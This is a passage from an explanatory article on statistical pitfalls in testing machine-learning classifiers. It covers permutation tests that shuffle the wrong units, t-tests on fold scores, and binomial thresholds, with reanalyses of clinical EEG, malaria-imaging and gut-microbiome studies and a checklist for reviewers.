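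Shuffling the labels of single cells matters more. Cells from the same patient share staining and lighting, so a classifier may get many of them right or wrong together. The shuffled accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.38 percentage points, about 1.26 times that of 27,558 independent coin tosses. If only the 200 patients were independent, a similar calculation would give about 4.5 points. The null distribution could therefore be up to 12 times too narrow.

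Even so, 94.6% is about ten of these larger standard deviations above 50%, so the conclusion that the classifier beats chance still holds. An accuracy of 52% would also have been highly significant in this test, even though it would have been little evidence that the classifier beats chance.

Al Kafi and colleagues had reason not to give each patient a single label, because 150 of the patients have both infected and uninfected cells. They could have shuffled labels within each patient. This would test whether the classifier can distinguish infected from uninfected cells within a patient, assuming those cells are exchangeable. The labels of the 50 uninfected patients would not change, because all their cells are uninfected.

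The procedure was reduced to make 1,000 permutations feasible. The full procedure tries 15 settings with 3 inner folds in each of 20 outer folds, then trains a final classifier in each outer fold, for a total of 920 trainings per run. A thousand permutations would therefore take 920,000 trainings, compared with 5,000 for the reduced version. It would be better to run fewer permutations of the full procedure, since 99 would take about 91,000 trainings and could still give a p-value as low as 0.01.

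### A t-test against the shuffled accuracies

Some researchers build a correct null distribution but then compare it with the real accuracy using a t-test. A t-test compares averages, so it divides the difference between the real accuracy and the mean shuffled accuracy by the standard error of that mean, which is the standard deviation of the shuffled accuracies divided by √B for B shuffles. Adding shuffles shrinks the standard error towards zero, even though a single accuracy varies as much as before.

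For example, suppose the real accuracy is 52%, and 1,000 shuffled accuracies have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error of their mean is 0.16 points, so a t-test gives t = 12.6 and a p-value of practically zero. But about 34% of the shuffled accuracies are 52% or higher, so the correct p-value is about 0.34.

If the shuffled accuracies follow a normal distribution, these are the false-positive rates at the 5% level:

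| Shuffles | One-sided t-test | Two-sided t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 51% |
| 100 | 43% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 95% |

With unlimited shuffles, any accuracy above the mean is significant in a one-sided test, so half of null studies give a false positive. In a two-sided test, almost every accuracy is significant. The error is easy to spot in an audit because nearly all p-values are close to 0 or 1. The researcher can fix it by calculating the usual permutation p-value from the existing shuffles.

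*Investigating singing imagery as an additional or alternative control task* (2026) used a paired t-test in this way. Fourteen people imagined movements, imagined singing or rested while researchers recorded their brain waves. To test the six-task classification, the researchers shuffled each participant's labels, reran the full analysis and compared the real accuracy with the accuracies from shuffled labels. Every participant's accuracy was significantly above chance (p < 0.001) in both versions of the experiment.

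The average accuracies were 59.7% and 60.7%, far above the one in six expected by chance, so the group result does not depend on the t-test, but the claim that every participant exceeded chance does. Accuracy had a standard deviation of nearly 20 points between participants, and the t-test would have called a participant's accuracy significant even if it was only slightly above the shuffled mean. Counting how many shuffled accuracies were at least as high as each participant's real accuracy would show whether the weakest participants exceeded chance.

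### A null distribution with the wrong mean

The singing study also reports the mean accuracy on shuffled labels. It was 16.7% in one version, exactly the expected one in six, but 19.6% in the other, which differed only in how participants imagined singing. The standard deviation was 0.9 points, apparently between participants, so chance cannot plausibly explain a difference of 2.9 points in an average over 14 people. If a step outside the cross-validation had used the labels, it should have raised both means. A reporting error is also possible. The discrepancy needs an explanation, although it is small compared with an accuracy of 60.7%.

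A researcher can judge whether a mean is unusual by dividing its distance from the expected value by its standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of shuffles. In the malaria study, the mean was 49.98% and the standard error was 0.012 points, which puts the mean 1.7 standard errors below 50%. A gap of that size is not unusual. Alve's original mean of 0.471 was about four standard errors below 0.5, if that version had a similar number of shuffles and a similar spread.

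A null distribution with too high a mean often indicates leakage, meaning that the classifier has received information about the test labels. Baygin and colleagues recommend checking both the analysis and the shuffling if accuracy stays high on permuted labels. Alve's null distribution with repeated selection had a mean of 0.564, although the selection used only training data and should not have helped on shuffled labels. Alve suspects that different folds chose different kinds of models, whose scores are not comparable when pooled. The p-value can still be valid, because the real labels went through the same selection, but the area under the curve may be misleading.

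Mean accuracy with shuffled labels can differ from 50% even when the permutation test is valid, so its expected value has to be worked out from the design. For example, the mean was 48.7% for the nearest-neighbour classifier under leave-one-out cross-validation. If the malaria study had shuffled labels within patients, the classifier could still have learned which patients have many infected cells, and the mean could have been above 50%.

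It is a mistake to just replace the 50% chance level with the mean accuracy on shuffled data. Hebart lists the belief that permutation tests exist to find an "empirical chance level" as a misunderstanding. If something other than the classes of interest raises accuracy, such as task order, the permutation test corrects for it only if the shuffled data contain the same problem.

A permutation test can be invalid even when its null distribution has the correct mean. Shuffling labels in every fold, or shuffling the labels of single cells from the same patient, leaves the mean near 50% but makes the distribution too narrow. For one run of cross-validation on n independent cases in two equal classes, a useful check is to compare the distribution's standard deviation with the coin-toss value, 50/√n percentage points. The linear classifier's standard deviation is about 1.28 times that value. A standard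 deviation close to the coin-toss value is a reason to ask how the researchers shuffled the labels, though it doesn't prove a mistake because classifiers differ.

### A checklist for reviewers

1. Did the researchers shuffle the labels before splitting the data, and use the new labels for both training and testing?
2. Did they shuffle independent units? Diagnoses should move between people, and task labels should stay within their scanning run.
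3. Did every shuffled run repeat all steps that use the labels, including feature selection, tuning, the choice of classifier and the construction of stratified folds?
4. Did they fix the number of folds and repetitions in advance? If not, did the shuffled runs include the same choice?
5. Did real and shuffled runs use the same number of folds and repetitions, and the same way of averaging?
6. Does the p-value come from counting shuffled accuracies, with 1 added to both numbers, and not from a t-test?
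7. How many different labellings does the design allow, and can the p-value fall below 0.05 at all?
8. Do the researchers report the mean and standard deviation of the shuffled accuracies, and do both make sense for the design?
9. If the shuffled procedure was simpler than the real one, which way does each difference push the p-value, and is the result strong enough to survive it?

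## What a wrong false-positive rate means for published claims

Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible effects, of which 300 are real, and their test has 60% power. They find 180 of the real effects. With a 5% false-positive rate, they also get 35 significant results from the 700 effects that are not real. So 180 of their 215 significant results, or 84%, are true.

Zeng and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 19% for t-tests on one run of 10-fold cross-validation. At that rate, there are 133 false positives, and only 58% of the significant results are true. With 30 repetitions of the cross-validation, the rate was 77%. A test that lenient also detects nearly every real effect. If its power is 95%, it gives 285 true positives and 539 false positives, so only 35% of the significant results are true.

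In general, the share of significant results that are true is

πW/(πW + (1 − π)α),

where π is the share of tested effects that are real, W is the power and α is the actual false-positive rate. Nobody knows π for a whole field, so the table gives the result for three values.

| Tested effects that are real | Rate 5%, power 60% | Rate 19%, power 60% | Rate 77%, power 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 26% | 12% |
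| 30% | 84% | 58% | 35% |
| 50% | 92% | 76% | 55% |

A significant result multiplies the odds that an effect is real by W/α. This factor is 12 in the first case, 3.2 in the second and 1.2 in the third, where a significant result is hardly evidence.

The calculation assumes that each effect is either absent or large enough to give the stated power, and that researchers run one test per effect. Trying several classifiers and reporting the best would raise α further. The assumed power of 60% is also a little low for the 19% test, because a lenient threshold detects more real effects. If a valid two-sided test has 60% power and the differences are normally distributed, the 19% test has about 82% power, and 65% of its significant results are true instead of 58%.

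A deflated test misses more real effects than a valid one. Take a study of 100 people that averages many repetitions of 2-fold cross-validation and then uses the binomial test, which requires 59% accuracy for significance. For the simple linear classifier, a threshold of 56.6% would give a true 5% false-positive rate. The binomial test's false-positive rate is 1.3%, and it has about 37% power for an effect that a valid test would detect with 60% power. Out of 1,000 tested effects, it finds 111 of the 300 real ones and gives 9 false positives. So 92% of the significant results are true, but the researchers miss 189 real effects instead of the 120 they would miss with a valid test.

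Lower power has no such benefit if the false-positive rate stays the same. In the simulations, the 5×2 t-test had about 28 percentage points less power than SHARP. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a drop in power from 60% to 32% reduces the share of significant results that are true from 84% to 73%.

### How common invalid tests are

Zeng and colleagues also surveyed published papers that compare models. They searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for papers from June 2020 to June 2025 in journals with an impact factor of at least 15, which are among the most cited. They started with 2,400 papers and narrowed them down:

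- 1,875 compared the performance of models.
- 867 of these clearly reported a p-value or confidence interval for the comparison.
- 265 of these clearly calculated it from scores on the test folds.
- 210 remained after the researchers removed papers that gave only confidence intervals, and one whose permutation test was invalid for another reason.

Of the 210 papers, 204 (97%) used a test that ignores fold dependence, most often a paired t-test or a Wilcoxon test. Of the other six, four used the corrected t-test, one used the 5×2 t-test and one used a version of the empirical test of differences.

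The 97% applies only to the 204 papers that explained their test well enough to classify, which are 11% of those that compared models. For most of the rest, readers can't tell from the text whether the researchers ran a valid test, or any test.

The problem was no rarer in journals with higher impact factors or stricter policies on statistics, data and code. It was also no rarer in papers that shared their data or code, and it did not decline over the five years. But with only six exceptions, the survey was unlikely to detect such links. All 16 papers that shared neither data nor code ignored fold dependence, but at the overall rate we would expect 15 or 16 of them to do so. Strict journals published many of these tests, which is better evidence that their policies don't reliably prevent the mistake. Sharing code doesn't prevent it either, because a t-test on fold scores runs without an error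 message. Zeng and colleagues think researchers and reviewers don't know about the problem, and they admit making the same mistake in their own earlier papers.

Many published claims of improvement come with no significance test at all. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a 2023 conference on medical imaging. More than 80% claimed that a new method beat the others, but only 13% of the papers on classification included a significance test. The median gain in accuracy was one percentage point and the median test set had 500 images, so a typical gain amounts to five more images classified correctly. If exactly one of the two models is right on 45 images, such a gain means that the new model is right on 25 of them and the old one on 20. If the models were equally accurate, the new one would be right on at least 25 of the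 45 by chance 28% of the time.

Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that each new method was no better than its closest rival, and found that it was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers. Their calculation starts with no preference for either method and gives a number close to a one-sided p-value, so 86% is roughly the share of papers that would have failed a one-sided test at the 5% level, not the share of claims that are false. They also had to estimate from other data how often two models classify the same images correctly.

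### An invalid test does not make a finding false

Zeng and colleagues warn against reading their 97% as the share of findings that are false. Dependence between folds distorts the estimated uncertainty, but the accuracy is still a fair estimate if nothing else went wrong. A large difference can still be significant under a valid test, and a model comparison may be only one part of a paper's argument.

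One finding that survives correction comes from a study of brain-wave tests for hidden awareness. In these tests, doctors ask an unresponsive patient to imagine a movement and look for a response in the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) ran ten published analyses on recordings from patients who had received no commands. Seven gave positive results in at most 6.9% of patients, but the other three did so in 14% to 23%.

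One of the three, published in 2011, compares the frequencies in the EEG during imagery and rest. It does not use cross-validation, but it has a similar flaw because it treats several measurements from one command as independent. Correcting this lowered the rate of positive results from 22.9% to 0.8% in a new group of patients who were given no commands. The corrected test still detected 93.4% of sessions in which stroke patients were imagining movements, down from 98.4%. So most of the original test's positive results in those sessions were correct, even though the test was invalid.

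The survey by Zeng and colleagues covers only comparisons between models, so the 97% figure does not apply to tests of whether accuracy is above chance. Methods for those tests vary. *From pronounced to imagined* uses a binomial threshold, whereas *Classification of sporadic Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease based on resting state scalp-recorded electroencephalogram-derived indices* (2026) shuffles the labels 10,000 times and repeats leave-one-out cross-validation each time. The second paper applies this test to its highest-scoring classifier, so its p-value is too small if the shuffled runs did not repeat the choice of classifier.

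### Two clinical studies tested again

Noirhomme and colleagues compared the binomial and permutation tests on data from two sets of patients. The first set came from *Probing command following in patients with disorders of consciousness* (Lule, Noirhomme and colleagues, 2013), which had reported that one patient who showed no response at the bedside followed commands through a brain–computer interface. The new analysis covered 16 patients with severe brain damage, of whom 13 were in a minimally conscious state, with some signs of awareness, and three were in a vegetative state.

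In each trial, the patient heard the words "yes", "no", "stop" and "go" 15 times each, and had to count one of them. A classifier then predicted from the EEG which of the four words the patient was counting, so chance accuracy was 25%. Each patient completed only 14 trials. Three patients reached the binomial threshold of seven correct under leave-one-out cross-validation. The table shows their results, with binomial p-values calculated from 7, 7 and 8 correct out of 14.

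| Patient | Leave-one-out accuracy | Binomial p | Permutation p | 2-fold accuracy, ten repetitions | Permutation p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.038 | 0.06 | 6% | 0.94 |
| B | 50% | 0.038 | 0.08 | 31% | 0.17 |
| C | 57% | 0.010 | 0.03 | 39% | 0.046 |

Only patient C's accuracy is significant by the permutation test, and it is significant in both the leave-one-out and 2-fold designs even though it fell from 57% to 39%. With 2 folds, the classifier trains on 7 trials instead of 13, which lowers accuracy, but repetition also narrows the null distribution. In patient C's shuffled data, 8% of leave-one-out accuracies reached 50%, compared with less than 1% of 2-fold accuracies. The binomial threshold of 50% was therefore too lenient for leave-one-out and too strict for 2-fold, and by that threshold patient C's accuracy was significant only with leave-one-out.

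For patients A and B, the change of design matters more than the change of test. Two valid tests can give different p-values for the same data because one classifier was trained on more trials than the other. Patient A's drop from 50% to 6% could mean that seven trials are too few to learn from, or that the leave-one-out result was luck, and fourteen trials are not enough to tell which.

Even patient C's result is weak evidence, because the researchers tested 16 patients. If none of the patients could follow commands, a valid test at the 5% level would still find at least one significant result 56% of the time. No patient's result remained significant after correction for multiple tests. It is also not very surprising that three patients had significant results on the binomial test. If each patient had an 8% chance of reaching the threshold under the null, three or more of the 16 would reach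 it 13% of the time, compared with 2% under the probabilities the binomial test assumes.

Noirhomme and colleagues argue that the threshold for everyday diagnosis should be set from the results of a large group of patients and healthy people. They object to a threshold that depends on how many patients a hospital has tested, because it would change with every new patient.

In the second study, the binomial test was too strict. Fourteen people with Parkinson's disease and 15 healthy controls imagined standing or walking during brain scans. A support vector machine trained on whole-brain scans from the two walking tasks averaged 62% accuracy across the two groups. This was below the binomial threshold of 66% but significant by the permutation test, because the null distribution was narrower than the binomial.

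Noirhomme and colleagues tried seven combinations of tasks with two sets of brain regions, and three of these 14 analyses were significant by the permutation test. They tested each one separately at the 5% level, so the 62% is suggestive at best. The paper also reports two results of 66% as significant by the binomial test in its text but not in its table. An exact calculation supports the table, since 19 correct out of 29 (65.5%) gives p = 0.068 and significance requires 20.

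### How to judge a claim from its text

A reader without the data can often still work out whether a claim would survive a better test:

1. **Find n, the number of independent cases.** If the claim concerns new patients, count patients and not samples.
2. **Find K and R**, the numbers of folds and repetitions.
3. **Find the test and the values that went into it.** Zeng and colleagues point out that 5-fold cross-validation repeated 100 times can give a test 500 fold scores or 100 averages. The degrees of freedom of a one-sample or paired t-test often settle this, since they are one less than the number of values.
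4. **Count the alternatives.** Look for other classifiers, settings, time points or sessions that could have produced the same claim.
5. **Decide which way the error goes** and recompute the result if possible, using the table below.
6. **Classify the claim.** It stands if it remains significant under every reasonable correction, and is unsupported if it fails even a mild one. Otherwise it is undecided.

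| Reported test | Likely error | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial test on one run, n = cases | Inflated | Assume a null distribution 1.3 to 1.5 times as wide |
| Binomial test on many repetitions of 2-fold, n = cases | Deflated | Accept significant results, treat others as undecided |
| Binomial test that counts every repetition | Inflated | Recalculate with n = cases |
| T-test on all fold scores | Inflated | Divide t by √(1 + KR/(K − 1)) |
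| Permutation test that reruns everything | None | Accept the p-value |
| Permutation test that leaves out a step | Usually inflated | Check how far the result lies above the shuffled accuracies |

The fourth row converts an ordinary t-test into the corrected one by dividing t by a constant, which doesn't require the fold scores. For one run of 10-fold cross-validation, the divisor is 1.45, so a two-sided p-value of 0.01 (t = 3.25) becomes 0.052 (t = 2.24). The original p-value has to be about 0.009 or less for the result to stay significant at the 0.05 level. With ten repetitions, the divisor is 3.5, so the original t has to be at least 6.9.

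For the binomial test, the factors of 1.3 and 1.5 come from the linear classifier and from the support vector machine with 40 features. *From pronounced to imagined* requires at least 48 correct out of 80. If the accuracy comes from a single run of cross-validation, a cautious reader would raise that threshold to between 50 and 52. A result of 48 or 49 would then be unsupported, 50 or 51 would be undecided, and 52 or more would be supported.

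*An explainable machine learning model based on multidimensional task-state electroencephalography* repeated feature selection and tuning for each of its 100 shuffles and added 1 to the numerator and denominator of the p-value, but it shuffled only the training labels. With a classifier like the linear one, this makes the null distribution too narrow by a factor of about 1.3. The claim would still hold if the real accuracy were more than about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean accuracy of the shuffles, instead of the usual 1.6.

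Finding the independent cases can be the hardest step. Medical Xpress' *Science needs a second opinion* (2013) describes a dispute over a 2011 *Lancet* study that found signs of awareness in three patients diagnosed as vegetative. The patients had to imagine moving a hand or their toes, and *Webappendix for Reanalysis of “Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state”* explains that each block contained only one kind of trial. Gorenshtein and colleagues note that the result depended on treating trials within a block as independent.

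### A worked case: choosing patients for training

In *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, Du Bois, Korik and colleagues (2026) used EEG to look for responses to commands. Patients with a positive result could then train with a brain–computer interface. According to Gorenshtein and colleagues, a session was positive if peak accuracy exceeded 70% or a paired t-test comparing task and baseline gave p < 0.05. A positive result in either of two sessions was enough to qualify for training.

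Du Bois and colleagues used cross-validation with K = 6 on about 90 trials, grouped in blocks, from one patient. They also ran a permutation test, in which they shuffled the trial labels 100 times and repeated the whole cross-validation each time. They calculated a p-value at each time point, correctly adding 1 to the numerator and denominator. But with ten independent time points, at least one would be significant in 40% of null sessions. The analysis also searched over several classifier configurations, and the publication does not state whether the folds kept blocks together. If they didn't, a classifier could recognise a block by slow changes in the signal, even if the patient did not respond to the commands.

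All of these problems would inflate the false-positive rate. Nobody can calculate by how much from the text alone, but Gorenshtein and colleagues measured the rate on 200 recordings without commands. The table shows the share of those recordings that gave a positive result.

| Analysis | Trials assigned to folds at random | Blocks kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for entering training | 96.0% | 42.5% |
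| Permutation test as described | 100% | 56.0% |
| Permutation test with the search repeated for each shuffle | 78.0% | 6.0% |

Correcting the false-positive rate requires both repeating the search in the shuffled runs and keeping each block within a single fold. Doing both brought the rate to 6.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.1% to 10.2%.

These figures come from one interpretation of the publication. Another version by the same researchers, which simplified several steps, gave a positive result in 22.2% of patients under the entry rule and in 2.3% when it also required the permutation test. When the researchers ran both versions on the same recordings, the positive results hardly overlapped.

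It is therefore unclear whether a positive result for an individual patient holds. It would hold if the original analysis kept blocks together and the result remained significant when the search was repeated. Gorenshtein and colleagues stress that they have not shown the original patients to be false positives, since those patients did receive commands. The rule is also used only to select people for training, where a false positive does less harm than it would in a decision about life support.

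### What a valid p-value leaves open

Even a perfect permutation test can only show that features and labels are related, not why. If a study of dementia includes each person's medication among the features, a classifier may learn who takes dementia drugs. This is a form of leakage, and the permutation test will correctly find a very strong relation.

In *Cross-cohort generalization limitations in gut microbiome-based Alzheimer's disease classifiers*, Chakravarthy (2026) reports a near-perfect result whose cause remains unclear. A logistic regression used the amounts of different gut bacteria in stool samples to distinguish 30 people with Alzheimer's disease from 30 healthy controls in China, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.996. Chakravarthy chose the bacteria and tuned the classifier using only the training cases in each fold. The area stayed between 0.989 and 0.999 over 50 repetitions,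 and none of 1,000 label shuffles reached the real result, so p = 1/1,001.

The permutation test had one small flaw, which was that it kept the folds balanced for the real labels while shuffling. This probably helps to explain why the areas under the curve for shuffled labels averaged 0.473 instead of 0.5. But the flaw cannot explain the real result, which was about five standard deviations (of 0.102 each) above that average.

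Chakravarthy then checked the technical records of the DNA sequencing. The average read length was 600 units for all 30 patients and 602 for all 30 controls. The classifier could not have used this difference directly, because the analysis cut every read to a fixed length. But the exact match between read length and group suggests that the laboratory may have processed the two groups separately, which could have changed the measured amounts of bacteria. A difference in bacteria produced this way would be as stable over repetitions, and as significant, as a real effect of the disease.

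Shuffling labels only among samples with the same read length would normally control for read length. Here it changes nothing, because everyone with the same read length also has the same diagnosis. More repetitions or permutations can't separate the two explanations either. Separating them would take new samples, with patients and controls processed together.

When Chakravarthy trained the classifier on three groups of people from other studies and tested it on these 60, the area was 0.812 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.93). This suggests that some of the difference between patients and controls is not specific to this data set, but it doesn't explain the 0.996.

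The same approach worked less well elsewhere. Across four groups from China and Kazakhstan, logistic regression had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.822 when trained and tested within one group, and 0.652 when tested on a group left out of training. For one left-out group it fell to 0.506, no better than guessing. The groups differed in diet, diagnosis and laboratory methods, and the study could not separate the effects of these differences. For a doctor in another hospital, accuracy on a new group of patients matters more than a p-value from the original group.
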